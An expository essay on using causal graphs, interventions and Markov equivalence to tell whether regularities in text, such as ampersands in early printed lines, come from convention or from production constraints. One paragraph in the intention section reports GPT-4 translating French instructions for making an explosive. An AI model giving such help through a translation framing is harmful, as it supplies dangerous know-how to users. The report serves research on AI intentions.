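# Convention and production constraint as Markov-equivalent causal models of text

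## Causal graphs and a pattern in text with two possible causes

A regularity in text can come from a convention or from a production constraint. A convention is, roughly, a regularity that people follow because others follow it, such as the capital letter at the start of an English sentence. A production constraint is a limit that tools, format, cost or handling impose on the text, regardless of what the writer wants. For example, telegrams were terse because telegraph companies charged by the word.

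Readers can often tell whether a pattern in a text comes from convention or from a production constraint. Sometimes no reader could, because the two explanations give every possible text exactly the same probability. Causal modelling can show when that happens. The field grew out of the statistics of the 1920s, and economists, epidemiologists, computer scientists and philosophers now use it. The problem affects historians who reconstruct a printing house's habits from its surviving books. It also affects language models, which learn human conventions from text that mostly comes without a record of how people produced it.

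Take a corpus of printed lines, each with the word "and" in it once, either spelled out or as an ampersand. Let Z be 1 if the line is full to the margin and 0 if it stops short. Let Y be 1 if the line has an ampersand and 0 if it has "and". The following shares are invented:

| | "and" (Y = 0) | ampersand (Y = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| line stops short (Z = 0) | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| line full to the margin (Z = 1) | 0.1 | 0.4 |

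Half the lines are full and half have ampersands. If the two features were independent, each of the four combinations would have a probability of 0.25. But 80% of full lines have an ampersand, compared with 20% of short lines.

In an author-intention model, the hidden cause of the pattern is a choice by the writer. On this account, some writers liked a compact page, so they ran their lines to the margin and wrote "&", while others liked an open page and mostly did neither. Whether that choice counts as a convention in the strict sense depends on why the writers made it. In a process-constraint model, the hidden cause is a production constraint at the press. This account supposes that some jobs were set in a narrow column, where lines fill up quickly and a typesetter short of room replaces "and" with "&".

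Early printing has examples of both causes. Fifteenth-century compositors, who set type by hand, had to pack every line tightly or the type would come loose on the press. Shute (2016), in *Pressed for Space*, compared William Caxton's two editions of the *Canterbury Tales* and counted the abbreviations that the compositor of the second edition added. The rate was 6.39 per 1,000 words in the verse, where the words end well short of the right margin and blank type fills the rest, and 13.47 in the prose, which had to run flush to both margins. It reached 25.49 in Richard Pynson's 1494 *Reynard the Fox*, which was set in columns averaging six words a line. The most common abbreviation was the ampersand for "and", and abbreviations clustered towards the ends of lines.

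That looks like the effect of a constraint. The comparison of verse with prose is the stronger evidence, since the book, author and compositor are the same on both sides, whereas Pynson's edition differs from Caxton's in shop, text and date as well as in column width. But the same compositor also changed "i" to "y" 697 times, 376 of them in the verse and 321 in the prose. Shute attributes these changes to the compositor's own preference, because they appeared whether or not the words had to fill the line.

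In other books, taste and constraint are harder to distinguish. Voeste (2022), in *Spelling variation and text alignment*, studied five German editions of a pilgrim guide to Rome, all from 1500, and found that abbreviation was the compositors' main device for filling lines evenly. Two of the editions came from one workshop and break their pages at the same words, so both presumably followed the same template. Yet their abbreviations fall in different places, and Voeste concludes that the compositors decided for themselves which words to shorten and where. The mismatch is good evidence that they did not simply copy the abbreviations, but weaker evidence that they were short of space, since compositors abbreviating on a whim would also produce a mismatch.

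### From strings to variables

The most that unlimited text alone can reveal is a string distribution, the probability of each possible text. *On the Proper Treatment of Units in Surprisal Theory* (2026) gives the standard definition. An alphabet is a finite set of symbols, a string is a finite sequence of them, and a language model, in the formal sense, is any probability distribution over the set of all strings. The probability of a string σ with T symbols splits into next-symbol steps:

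p(σ) = p(σ₁) × p(σ₂ | σ₁) × … × p(σ_T | σ₁ … σ_T₋₁) × p(end | σ)

The bar means "given", and the last factor is the probability that the string stops there. Any distribution over strings can be factored this way, even if the writer thought of the last word first, so the formula implies nothing about causes.

For the printed lines, the alphabet needs letters, a space, the ampersand and a mark that a transcriber puts after every full line. Z and Y are then functions of the string, and each cell of the table is a sum of string probabilities. For example, the 0.4 in the bottom right cell is the total probability of all strings that have both the ampersand and the full-line mark. Features that anyone can read off the text or its record are visible variables. A cause that nobody recorded is a hidden, or latent, variable. Whether a variable is hidden depends on which record the reader has. For example,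 a reader needs the book to measure the column, because the transcription doesn't include its width.

### Arrows and the Markov condition

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. It is a directed acyclic graph, or DAG, if following the arrows never leads from a variable back to itself. The direct causes of a variable are its parents, and the variables reached by following arrows from it are its descendants. The variable C is 1 for a narrow column and 0 for a wide one. The process-constraint story has the arrows C → Z and C → Y. The author-intention story has the arrows I → Z and I → Y, where I is the writer's taste for a compact page.

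What ties a graph to probabilities is the Markov condition: given its parents, each variable is independent of everything that is not its descendant. Two variables are independent given a third if, once the value of the third is known, learning one of them does nothing to the probability of the other. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, set out the factorisation that follows from the condition, in which the joint probability is the product of each variable's probability given its parents. For the narrow column this is

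P(C, Z, Y) = P(C) × P(Z | C) × P(Y | C)

Suppose half the lines come from narrow columns. A line is full with probability 0.9 in a narrow column and 0.1 in a wide one, and it has an ampersand with probability 0.875 in a narrow column and 0.125 in a wide one. The share of lines that are full and have an ampersand is then 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.875 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.125 = 0.4, as in the table. The other three cells also match. Full and short lines have ampersands equally often within each column width, 87.5% of the time in narrow columns and 12.5% in wide ones, so the whole association between Z and Y comes from mixing narrow and wide columns.

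The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) describes two ways the Markov condition can fail that matter for text. First, the variables may be too coarse. If "narrow" covers columns from four to nine words a line, a full line is still evidence of how narrow its column was, so Z and Y stay associated even among narrow columns. Second, the variables may overlap in what they measure, so that they are correlated with no causal relation between them. Features of a single string overlap easily. Replacing "and" with an ampersand, which takes less room, also changes how full the line is. A study of real pages would have to account for this overlap, which the example ignores.

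### Chain, fork and collider

D-separation is the rule for reading independences off a large graph. We check every path between two variables, whichever way its arrows point, to see whether it is blocked. There are three cases, each an arrangement of three variables.

In the chain C → Z → Y, a narrow column (C) fills the line (Z), and a full line leads the compositor to use an ampersand (Y). Column width and ampersands are therefore associated. Column width affects the ampersand only by filling the line, so conditioning on Z blocks the path, and the association vanishes among lines that are equally full.

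In a fork, Z ← C → Y, the column affects each feature separately, as in the worked numbers. Conditioning on C again blocks the path. Khamseh (2025), in *Methods for Causal Inference*, gives the example of smoking, which causes both yellow teeth and lung cancer. Anyone who leaves smoking out of the graph will wrongly draw an edge between the two.

A collider works the other way round, because conditioning on it or on any of its descendants opens a path that was closed. Suppose that in I → Y ← C, the writer's taste and the column width both produce ampersands, and neither influences the other. Taste and width are then independent across the corpus but dependent among lines with an ampersand. For example, suppose each cause is present in half the lines, and an ampersand appears exactly when at least one is present. Given an ampersand, the probability of a narrow column is 2/3. If the writer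 is also known to like a compact style, the probability drops to 1/2, since that taste already accounts for the ampersand. If the writer is known to have no such taste, it rises to 1.

Two variables are d-separated by a set of others if that set blocks every path between them. A set blocks a path if the path contains a chain or fork whose middle variable is in the set, or a collider that is outside the set along with all its descendants. *Causal Models* and *Generalization of Pearl's Front-Door Criterion* (2026) both state the theorem that a distribution factorises according to a DAG exactly when every d-separation in the DAG holds as an independence in the distribution.

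In both the chain and the fork, the two outer variables are independent given the middle one, which is Z in the chain and C in the fork. If the nodes are relabeled to match, the two graphs imply the same independences, so independences alone can't distinguish them. Such graphs are called Markov equivalent.

Blocking the fork requires a record of C, which a transcription lacks. When a common cause is unrecorded, researchers often leave it out of the graph and join its effects with a double-headed arrow, Z ↔ Y. This notation suits a reader who has only the text, because it shows that something unrecorded affects both features without specifying whether it is a column or a taste.

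### Seeing and doing

A graph is causal when it also predicts the effects of interventions. An intervention, such as do(Z = 1), replaces whatever normally determines Z with a fixed value and leaves every other mechanism unchanged, so it deletes the arrows into Z on the graph. Wang and colleagues use the term "modularity" for the assumption that the other mechanisms do not change, and they note that real systems can violate it.

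In the corpus, the probability of an ampersand rises to 0.8 when the line is full. The fork and the chain fit the same table of probabilities, but they give different probabilities of an ampersand if a printer pads every line with blank type until it reaches the margin. In the fork, padding breaks the link between full lines and narrow columns, so it doesn't affect the ampersands, and P(Y = 1 | do(Z = 1)) is 0.5. In the chain, fullness itself prompts the ampersand, so this probability is 0.8.

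The difference between seeing and doing can be large enough to reverse a decision. In *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, Park and Lee (2026) give the example of a clinic where physicians give treatment 0 to the oldest fifth of patients and treatment 1 to everyone else. Age also affects recovery, but the records omit it. With one set of numbers their model permits, nobody on treatment 0 recovers and 37.5% of those on treatment 1 do, so treatment 1 looks better. But 40% of patients would recover if everyone got treatment 0, and only 30% if everyone got treatment 1. Treatment 0 looked useless only because the patients who received it were too old to recover on either treatment.

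For the ampersands, changing the column width would distinguish the two explanations. If the whole corpus were reset in wide columns, the share of lines with an ampersand would fall from 50% to 12.5% under the process-constraint model, using the numbers above, but stay at 50% under the author-intention model, where column width has no effect on Y. Shute's comparison of verse with prose is fairly close to this experiment, except that Chaucer decided which tales were in prose, so they were not randomly assigned.

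### Limits in principle and limits of sample size

Sampling error in the estimated table shrinks as more text is collected. With 100 independently drawn lines, the standard error in the 0.4 cells is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 100), or about 0.05. With 10,000 lines it is about 0.005, and with a million about 0.0005. If one theory predicts 0.40 for a cell and another predicts 0.38, 100 lines are too few to distinguish them, but 10,000 are almost certainly enough.

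*A Distributional Perspective on Word Learning in Neural Language Models* (2025) distinguishes between the underlying distribution that researchers assume generated the strings and the model they fit to those strings. With more data, a good estimate gets closer to the underlying distribution. The *Causal Models* entry sets this estimation problem aside by assuming that the investigator already knows the true distribution perfectly, and examines which causal structures remain possible.

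If the author-intention model and the process-constraint model give every string the same probability, no amount of text can show which is correct. By Bayes' rule, each new line multiplies the odds between the two models by the ratio of the probabilities they give it, which is always 1. A reader who starts at ten to one in favour of the author-intention model is still at ten to one after a million lines. *The Observational Partial Order of Causal Structures with Latent Variables* (Ansanelli, Wolfe and Spekkens, 2025) covers the general case: observational data can at best identify a class of causal structures that yield the same distributions, never one structure within the class.

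The ampersand table is a tiny part of a string distribution, but other features of the text may not distinguish the two models either. For example, Shute's compositors abbreviated mostly near the right-hand edge of the line, where they ran out of room. An author-intention model predicts the same clustering if it includes a writer who likes compact pages and therefore abbreviates mostly near the edge. This explanation is less natural, but whether it is worse depends on which assumptions are allowed about each model's hidden cause.

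## What makes a regularity a convention or a byproduct of production

The evidence that could separate a convention from a production constraint depends on how the two terms are defined. Most philosophers start from the definition of convention that David Lewis gave in *Convention* (1969), which *Convention for One Thought* (2026) calls arguably still the received view. Lewis was interested in coordination problems, in which people want their actions to fit together and can achieve this in more than one way. Dates are an example, since "4/5" means 4 May in London and April 5 in New York. Writers and readers don't much mind whether the day or the month comes first, as long as they agree. Suppose writer and reader each score 1 if the reader gets the right date and 0 otherwise. If both treat the first number as the day, neither gains by switching alone, and the same holds if both treat it as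 the month. Each arrangement is an equilibrium, and a community has to settle on one.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) quotes the exceptionless form of the definition. A regularity R among the members of a population, in a situation that keeps coming up, is a convention if the following five things hold every time:

1. Everyone conforms to R. In London, everyone puts the day first.
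2. Everyone expects everyone else to conform.
3. Everyone has roughly the same preferences about who does what. For example, nobody profits from readers turning up on the wrong day.
4. If all, or all but one, conform to R, everyone prefers that the last person conform too.
5. There is another regularity, R′, that nobody could follow at the same time as R, and everyone would feel the same way about R′ if all, or all but one, followed that instead.

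These facts must also be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on.

The fifth clause makes conventions arbitrary. Londoners would put the month first if the people around them did. A clerk filling in a printed form with boxes for day, month and year, in that order, also puts the day first. But the clerk would do so whatever other clerks wrote, so the form is a production constraint. In a more extreme case from Lewis, no human language relies on ultrasonic whistles, but this isn't a convention because people couldn't use such a language.

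A convention backed by penalties is still a convention rather than a constraint. Lewis points out that driving on the right is conventional in the United States even though the highway patrol punishes people for driving on the left, because drivers would move to the left if everyone else did, regardless of the patrol. Similarly, a newspaper's date format can be conventional even if a copy editor corrects every deviation.

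Critics have attacked nearly every part of the definition. Tyler Burge objected in 1975 that people can follow a convention without knowing that there is an alternative. Burge imagined an isolated society whose religion teaches that its language is the only possible one. Burge argued that the language is still conventional because it arose by historical accident and its speakers could have learned another with similar effort. Burge's version suits old texts better, since a scribe's beliefs about alternatives rarely leave a trace. Others think arbitrariness comes in degrees. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Cailin O'Connor measures it by how likely each solution was to emerge, and concludes that almost everything is at least slightly conventional.

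Ruth Millikan gave a much less demanding account in *Language Conventions Made Simple* (1998). A convention, in her account, is a pattern that people reproduce from earlier instances and that spreads partly through the weight of precedent, not just because it works better than the alternatives. People don't have to intend to coordinate or have any view of what others expect, and not everyone has to conform. To take Margaret Gilbert's example, a circle of friends can have a convention of sending thank-you notes after dinner parties even if few of them still do it.

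Millikan's account fits writers who do what their teachers did, but it may also count too many regularities as conventions. When scribes copy a misspelling from one manuscript to the next, it also spreads from earlier instances, even if none of them cares how anyone spells the word. Scribes who would copy a different spelling just the same are merely copying, while those who would correct it are following precedent.

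### Intention and adaptation

A writer can also have a purpose that has nothing to do with what others do. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) define an agent as intending an outcome of its action if some other action would have been just as good had it also been guaranteed to bring about that outcome. Alice intends her plants to grow when she waters them, because she would no longer want to water them if they were going to grow anyway. If Bob burns down his garage for the insurance and the fire destroys Alice's car, he intends the payment but not the damage to the car, because a guarantee that the car would be destroyed anyway would give him no reason to leave the garage standing.

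The formal version compares policies, which are rules for choosing actions. For a single outcome O, policy π, alternative policy π̂ and utility U, the main condition is

E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π̂, with O held at the value it has under π]

where E is the expected value. With several outcomes, the set held fixed must contain nothing superfluous, which keeps side effects out.

Suppose a telegram costs 10 cents a word. The full message has 20 words and costs $2, while a clipped version has 10 words and costs $1. The sender would pay 30 cents for the full version's smoother wording. In cents, the clipped version is worth −100 and the full one −200 + 30 = −170, so the sender clips. If the full version were guaranteed to cost only $1, it would be worth −70 and the sender would choose it, so the sender intended the low price. If the full version were guaranteed to sound brisk, it would still be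 worth −170 and the sender would still clip, so the sender did not intend the briskness. The telegram company's price is a production constraint, but it shapes the text through the sender's intention to save money.

Ward and colleagues also define intention in a way that requires no knowledge of the agent's utility. Under this definition, an agent intended an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome changes what the agent does. They apply it to software agents that other researchers had trained to play CoinRun, a video game with a coin at the right-hand end of every level. An agent that runs to the right could be trying to reach the coin or the end of the level, and footage of those levels is consistent with both. When the researchers put the coin directly in front of the agent, it still carried on to the end of the level, so it had not been trying to reach the coin. An agent trained with coins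 in varied places did go to the coins.

The guarantee must not change anything else, though. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. At face value, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user. But Ward and colleagues suggest that the added sentence may have alerted the model to what it was translating, or changed how it weighed helpfulness against harm.

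*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar test to decide what counts as an agent. Agents are systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions had different effects. In one example, a mouse stands on ice with cheese to its right 90% of the time and to its left otherwise. It slips the wrong way a quarter of the time, so it gets the cheese 70% of the time if it chooses right (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1) and 30% if it chooses left. If the cheese is usually on the left instead, a mouse that knows this goes left. A rock that happens to block a pipe perfectly doesn't adapt when the pipe gets wider, so it is not an agent.

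The mouse has to know about the change, for instance from repeated trials, and so do people who follow a convention. Lewis notes that a Welsh speaker wouldn't switch languages the moment the neighbours did, but would urgently try to conform if he slept for twenty years and woke to find them speaking something else. So changing one colleague's dates for one afternoon would be a poor test of whether an office's date format is a convention.

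By the same test, a tool's status depends on where we draw its boundary. A thermostat doesn't adapt if someone rewires the heater to cool the room, but its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the change. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat as an agent only together with the process that created it. Similarly, a form with the day box first limits the clerk, but whoever designed the form may have been following a convention.

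The tests for the three kinds of cause are:

| Possible cause | Change to make | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| individual intention | the intended outcome happens anyway | the writer has no more need of the pattern |
| shared convention | everyone else follows the alternative for long enough to be noticed | the writer switches too |
| production constraint | the writer wants something else, but the limit stays | the pattern stays |

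More than one of these explanations can apply to the same text. People who follow a convention usually intend something by it, such as helping the reader find the right day.

### Hard cases

Constraints can create conventions. In Lewis's hometown of Oberlin, Ohio, local telephone calls used to cut off without warning after three minutes. Both people wanted to resume the call, but if both dialled they would get a busy signal, and if neither did the call would not resume. Residents settled on having the original caller ring back. Lewis thought other rules would have worked almost as well, such as having the older person call. The cutoff was a technical limit, and the rule for dealing with it was a convention that lasted about a decade, until the cutoffs ended.

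Other conventions outlast the limits that produced them. On most typewriters every character took up the same width, and a typist could widen a gap only by whole spaces. Typing schools taught two spaces after a full stop. These limits only partly explain the practice, since printers had put wider spaces between sentences long before typewriters existed. Typists may have been imitating print as closely as the machine allowed.

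The typewriter can't explain why some people still type two spaces on a computer. On Millikan's account the practice is a convention if they picked it up from teachers and colleagues and it spread through precedent. Lewis's definition fits less well, because few readers care how wide the gap is, though it fits better for co-authors who want their chapters to match. If someone gets nothing out of typing two spaces but would continue even if everyone they knew had stopped, their habit meets none of the three tests. A typewritten letter from 1950 and an email from 2010 can therefore contain the same characters for different reasons. In 2020 Microsoft Word began marking the double space as an error, so a tool now also pushes writers towards the newer convention of a single space.

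News stories that put the main facts first are harder to classify, because historians disagree about how the practice began. The popular explanation is that correspondents in the American Civil War sent the essentials first because telegraph lines kept failing. David Mindich, in *Just the Facts* (1998), drew attention instead to Edwin Stanton, Lincoln's secretary of war, whose official dispatches were early examples of the form. Horst Pöttker, in *News and Its Communicative Quality* (2003), examined New York newspapers and found that the form became common only in the 1880s. He concluded that newspapers adopted it to communicate the news to readers more effectively.

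The late date is good evidence that failing telegraph lines were not the main cause, since newspapers had used the telegraph since the 1840s. It is weaker evidence against cost, which would have remained a reason for brevity after the lines improved. The telegraph doesn't keep the practice going today, but coordination between reporters and editors might. If editors shorten stories by cutting from the bottom, reporters have reason to put dispensable material there, and as long as reporters do so, editors have reason to cut from the bottom. In principle they could reverse both habits, but that would work less well because readers who stop after a paragraph would miss the news, so the practice is at most partly conventional.

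A novel could lack the letter e because its author chose to avoid it, as Georges Perec did in his French novel *La Disparition* (1969), or because the typist had a broken key and patiently found other words. Chance would almost never produce such a book. If about 12.7% of letters in English are e's and we treat letters as independent, a run of just 100 letters has no e about once in 800,000 tries. Repairing the key would distinguish the other two causes, because the typist would go back to using e and Perec would not.

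Ernest Vincent Wright, who wrote the e-less English novel *Gadsby* (1939), reported tying down his typewriter's E bar so that no e could slip in. The tied bar was a real mechanical limit, but Wright chose it as a means to an end. Ward and colleagues count the necessary steps towards an intended result as intended too. Their definition also allows for several reasons at once. If Perec wanted both a book without the letter and the achievement of having written it that way, a machine that removed every e from an ordinary draft would have given him only the first, so the guarantee in their definition has to cover both outcomes. Neither Wright's novel nor Perec's shows a shared convention, unless the author left out the letter because others did.

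### Why the label needs more than the string distribution

All these definitions depend on what would happen in circumstances other than those that produced the text. Under Lewis's definition, writers would follow another regularity if others did, and under Millikan's, a different precedent would have produced a different copy. The tests for intention and agency involve changing outcomes or effects, and the test for a constraint involves changing what the writer wants. Conventions add a complication because people respond to each other. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) develops causal models for such cases, which can be used to check whether an intervention would have a given effect in every equilibrium. There may be more than one equilibrium, as with the two date formats.

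Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, sort such questions into the three layers of a hierarchy named after the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The first two layers are seeing and doing. The third covers counterfactual questions about how a past case would have turned out if something had been different. For example, suppose a clerk wrote the day first in a date, as the clerk's colleagues did. A counterfactual question is whether the clerk would still have done so if the colleagues had written the month first.

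A structural causal model consists of hidden background variables with a probability distribution and a function for each visible variable that sets its value from the background and other visible variables. Running the functions gives the first layer, replacing one function with a constant gives the second, and comparing different replacements under the same background values gives the third. Unlimited text gives full knowledge of the first layer for the features it records.

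Bareinboim and colleagues proved the causal hierarchy theorem, which says that for almost every such model, the facts at one layer do not determine all the facts at the layers above. "Almost every" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over models has zero probability of being an exception, though exceptions exist. Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, note that in a fully deterministic model, experiments settle every counterfactual. Tools can come close to this. For example, a typewriter with its E bar tied down never prints an e. But such exceptions help only people who can experiment. Ibeling and Icard also show that, without assumptions, the observed distribution never determines all the effects of interventions, so a reader who has only text cannot work them all out for any model.

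Even if the definitions concern the upper layers and text supplies only the lowest, text might be enough to determine whether a regularity is a convention or a byproduct of production. The theorem is about all the facts at a layer, and a distribution that leaves some of them open might still settle the one we care about.

Text alone can never prove that one writer's dates depended on another's, however closely they match. For any distribution over strings, we can build a model in which one hidden draw picks the entire text, including every date. No date in this model influences any other, yet the model gives every string the right probability. The model is unnatural, and most people would reject it, but they would be relying on an assumption about how people produce text.

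Particular causal questions can be answered with assumptions or experiments. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (Wu and Wang, 2026) classifies causal questions by what is required to answer them. An experiment can answer a second-layer question, such as how often customers would clip their telegrams under each pricing scheme. Whether the price caused a particular customer to clip is a third-layer question, because it depends on what the same person would have done under both schemes.

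Suppose a telegraph office randomly charges some customers by the word and others a flat rate, and half of each group clip their messages. Perhaps the price affects nobody, and half the customers always clip. Or perhaps it affects everybody, with half clipping only when they pay by the word and the other half only when they pay a flat rate. The second explanation is odd, but the experiment can't rule it out. A customer who paid by the word and clipped would also have clipped at a flat rate under the first explanation, but not under the second. Ibeling and Icard give an abstract example with the same structure.

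Suppose instead that 90% of customers clip when paying by the word and 30% clip at the flat rate. Then at least 60% of customers clip only when paying by the word, and at most 70% do, since only 70% write in full at the flat rate. So among those who clipped when paying by the word, the price made the difference for between 67% and 78%. If we also assume that paying by the word never makes anyone write more fully (monotonicity), the share is exactly two-thirds.

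Monotonicity seems a safe assumption for telegrams, since hardly anyone would use more words because each one cost more. But the 90% and 30% figures don't test it, because they are consistent with any value from 67% to 78%. More generally, Ibeling and Icard prove that no assumption strong enough to justify every counterfactual inference can be verified statistically, even with unlimited experiments.

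## Different arrows, same distribution: Markov equivalence

From unlimited text, a reader could learn exactly how often each combination of visible features occurs. But if two causal graphs are consistent with exactly the same sets of frequencies, no amount of reading can tell them apart. When all causes are visible, researchers can identify every such pair using a theorem from 1990. Hidden causes make the problem much harder, as do filters that keep some texts and discard others. Even without filters, researchers have fully solved the problem with hidden causes only for graphs with up to three visible variables.

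### The Verma–Pearl theorem

The printed lines can supply a third visible feature. Let W be 1 if the line has some abbreviation other than the ampersand, and 0 if it has none. A full line can lead a compositor to abbreviate, but abbreviating can also make room for one more word and so fill the line. The arrows could therefore point either way. If no arrow joins W and Y directly, there are four ways to connect both of them to Z:

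| Graph | What happens at the press |
|---|---|
| chain, W → Z → Y | another abbreviation makes room for a word that fills the line, and the full line leads to an ampersand |
| reversed chain, W ← Z ← Y | an ampersand makes room for a word that fills the line, and the full line leads to another abbreviation |
| fork, W ← Z → Y | a full line leads to both |
| collider, W → Z ← Y | both make room for extra words, so both affect whether the line is full |

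Suppose, as before, that half the lines are full and that ampersands appear in 80% of full lines and 20% of short ones. Other abbreviations appear in 60% of full lines and 20% of short ones, independently of the ampersands once we know whether the line is full. In the fork, the probability that a line is full and has both an ampersand and another abbreviation is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.24. The chain starts with the 40% of lines that have another abbreviation. Three-quarters of these are full, so the probability is 0.4 × 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.24. The reversed chain starts with the 50% of lines that have an ampersand. Of these, 80% are full, so the probability is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.24. The three graphs also give the same probabilities for the other seven combinations.

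Verma and Pearl (1990), in *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models*, explain this agreement by Bayes' rule. The products P(W) × P(Z | W) and P(Z) × P(W | Z) both equal the joint probability P(W, Z), so anyone who has the probabilities for one of the three graphs can calculate them for the other two.

The collider doesn't fit this corpus. It makes W and Y independent across all lines, so they would appear together in 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% of lines. The actual share is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 26%.

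Coons, Hollering and Paul (2026) give the modern form of the general theorem in *Polyhedral Geometry of Degree-Bounded Characteristic Imset Polytopes*. The skeleton of a graph is what remains when we erase the arrowheads. A collider a → b ← c is unshielded if no arrow joins a and c. Two directed acyclic graphs are Markov equivalent exactly when they have the same skeleton and the same unshielded colliders. The four graphs above share the skeleton W — Z — Y, but only the last has an unshielded collider.

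Verma and Pearl's proof shows that the pattern of independences determines both the skeleton and the unshielded colliders. It determines the skeleton because two variables with no arrow between them become independent after conditioning on all their parents, while no conditioning set separates two variables that an arrow joins. It determines the unshielded colliders because, when two unjoined variables share a neighbour, every set that separates them excludes the neighbour if it is a collider and includes it if it is not. Verma and Pearl also proved that no other property of the graph affects the independences, because when two graphs share these two properties, every open path in one has a counterpart in the other.

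Shielded colliders don't affect Markov equivalence. If an arrow also joined W and Y, the graph would not imply that any two of the three features are independent, with or without conditioning on the third, and all six acyclic ways of directing the three arrows would fit every possible distribution. Coons and colleagues give an equivalent pair of four-variable graphs in which three of the variables are all joined to each other and the collider is at a different variable in each graph.

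*Lower Bounds on the Size of Markov Equivalence Classes* (2025) also gives a rule for single arrows, which it credits to a 1995 paper by David Chickering. Reversing the arrow a → b produces an equivalent graph exactly when b's parents, other than a, are the same as a's parents. In the chain W → Z → Y, W has no parents and Z's only parent is W, so we can reverse W → Z and get the fork. We can't reverse Z → Y first, because Z has a parent, W, that Y lacks, and the result would be the collider. In the fork, Z has no parents, so we can then reverse Z → Y and get the reversed chain.

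Text can sometimes show which way an arrow points. Suppose the collider is the true graph, and a full line also leads the compositor to put narrower spaces between words. The unshielded collider fixes the direction of the two arrows into Z. The arrow from Z to the spacing can't be reversed either, since that would create new unshielded colliders. A reader could work out these directions from the frequencies by assuming that no independence comes from effects that happen to cancel, and that there are no hidden causes. The second assumption is needed because the independences would be the same if W and Z had a hidden common cause instead of an arrow between them.

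### One table from three mechanisms

The original ampersand table has only two features, so there is no third to help tell the causal models apart. In the table, 40% of lines are full and have an ampersand, 40% are short and have "and", and each of the other two combinations accounts for 10%. *Distinguishability of causal structures under latent confounding and selection* (Carey, Ansanelli and colleagues, 2025) lists three kinds of mechanism that can produce such a correlation: one variable influences the other, a hidden cause influences both, or the data come from a sample whose selection depends on both. The paper illustrates selection with hospital patients. Obesity is associated with higher mortality in the general population, but it could be associated with lower mortality among hospital patients, because those who are underweight may be underweight because of a serious disease.

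Each mechanism can produce the ampersand table.

In the model with a shared hidden cause, a fair coin H determines what kind of job the line belongs to. Within each kind, the two features are independent, and each is present with probability q in one kind and 1 − q in the other. The probability that a line is full and has an ampersand is then ½q² + ½(1 − q)². Setting this equal to 0.4 gives q² − q + 0.1 = 0, so q = (1 + √0.6)/2, or about 0.887, and 1 − q is about 0.113. The coin could stand for the column width or the writer's taste.

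In this model, Z directly affects Y. Half the lines are full. A full line gets an ampersand with probability 0.8, and a short line gets one with probability 0.2.

Suppose each line is a proverb, and the printer has more proverbs than will fit in the book. One fair coin decides whether a line is full, and another decides whether it has an ampersand, so each combination initially has probability 0.25. An editor then filters the lines, keeping every line in which the features match but only one in four of the others. This leaves 62.5% of the original lines.

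| | Hidden cause | Direct effect | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| full, ampersand | ½(0.887² + 0.113²) = 0.4 | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 | 0.25 / 0.625 = 0.4 |
| full, "and" | 0.887 × 0.113 = 0.1 | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 | 0.0625 / 0.625 = 0.1 |
| short, ampersand | 0.113 × 0.887 = 0.1 | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 | 0.0625 / 0.625 = 0.1 |
| short, "and" | ½(0.113² + 0.887²) = 0.4 | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 | 0.25 / 0.625 = 0.4 |

In graph form, the filter is a collider, Z → S ← Y, where S is 1 if the line survives. Every line in the book has S = 1, so anyone who reads the book is conditioning on S, which makes the independent features Z and Y look related.

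Production constraints often act as filters. Suppose a computer form doesn't have room for both a long first name and a long surname, so it rejects anyone who has both. Half of first names and half of surnames are long, independently of each other. The three combinations that fit then each make up a third of the stored records. Half the people on file with short first names have long surnames, but nobody with a long first name does. A reader of the file might think that parents with long surnames deliberately choose short first names.

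The same limit can also act as a cause. If clerks shorten the surname whenever both names are long, everyone gets into the file, and half the records have a long first name and a short surname. With the filter, the share was one-third, but we can use this difference to tell the two cases apart only because we know how common long names are in the population. If a third of first names were long, the clerks' shortening would also produce three equal shares. Someone with only the file could not tell whether the form had turned people away or the clerks had changed their names. The same ambiguity arises with character limits on real messages.

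### Intervening on the features

Interventions distinguish the three mechanisms. To carry out do(Z = 1), the printer again pads every line to the margin, and to carry out do(Y = 1), the printer changes every "and" to an ampersand. In the filter model, the editor selects lines after the intervention, and the probabilities apply only to the lines the editor keeps.

As with the fork and the chain earlier, padding leaves the share of ampersands at 0.5 if there is a shared hidden cause and raises it to 0.8 if Z affects Y directly. Forcing an ampersand leaves half the lines full in both cases. With the filter, padding makes every line full, so the half with an ampersand match and all survive, but only a quarter of the half with "and" survive. The share of ampersands in the book is then 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.125) = 0.8. The calculation for forcing an ampersand, do(Y = 1), is the same with the features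 swapped.

| | Ampersands among full lines, as observed | Ampersands after do(Z = 1) | Full lines after do(Y = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| hidden cause | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| direct effect of Z on Y | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| filter | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

A direct effect of Y on Z would give 0.5 and 0.8 in the last two columns, so each of the four possibilities gives a different pair of numbers. In the filter model, padding raises the share of ampersands by changing which lines survive, without changing the word in any line. The intervention therefore has to come before the filter. Padding the lines of the finished book would leave the share at 0.5, just as with a hidden cause.

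A causal diagram can easily hide the difference between a filter and a hidden cause. Carey and colleagues criticise a 2024 graphical method that replaces both with the same double-headed arrow. In their counterexample, a stricter version of the editor keeps only matched pairs, half of which have the value 0 for both variables. If we force one variable to 0 before the selection, the other is 0 in every surviving pair, which a hidden cause could not produce.

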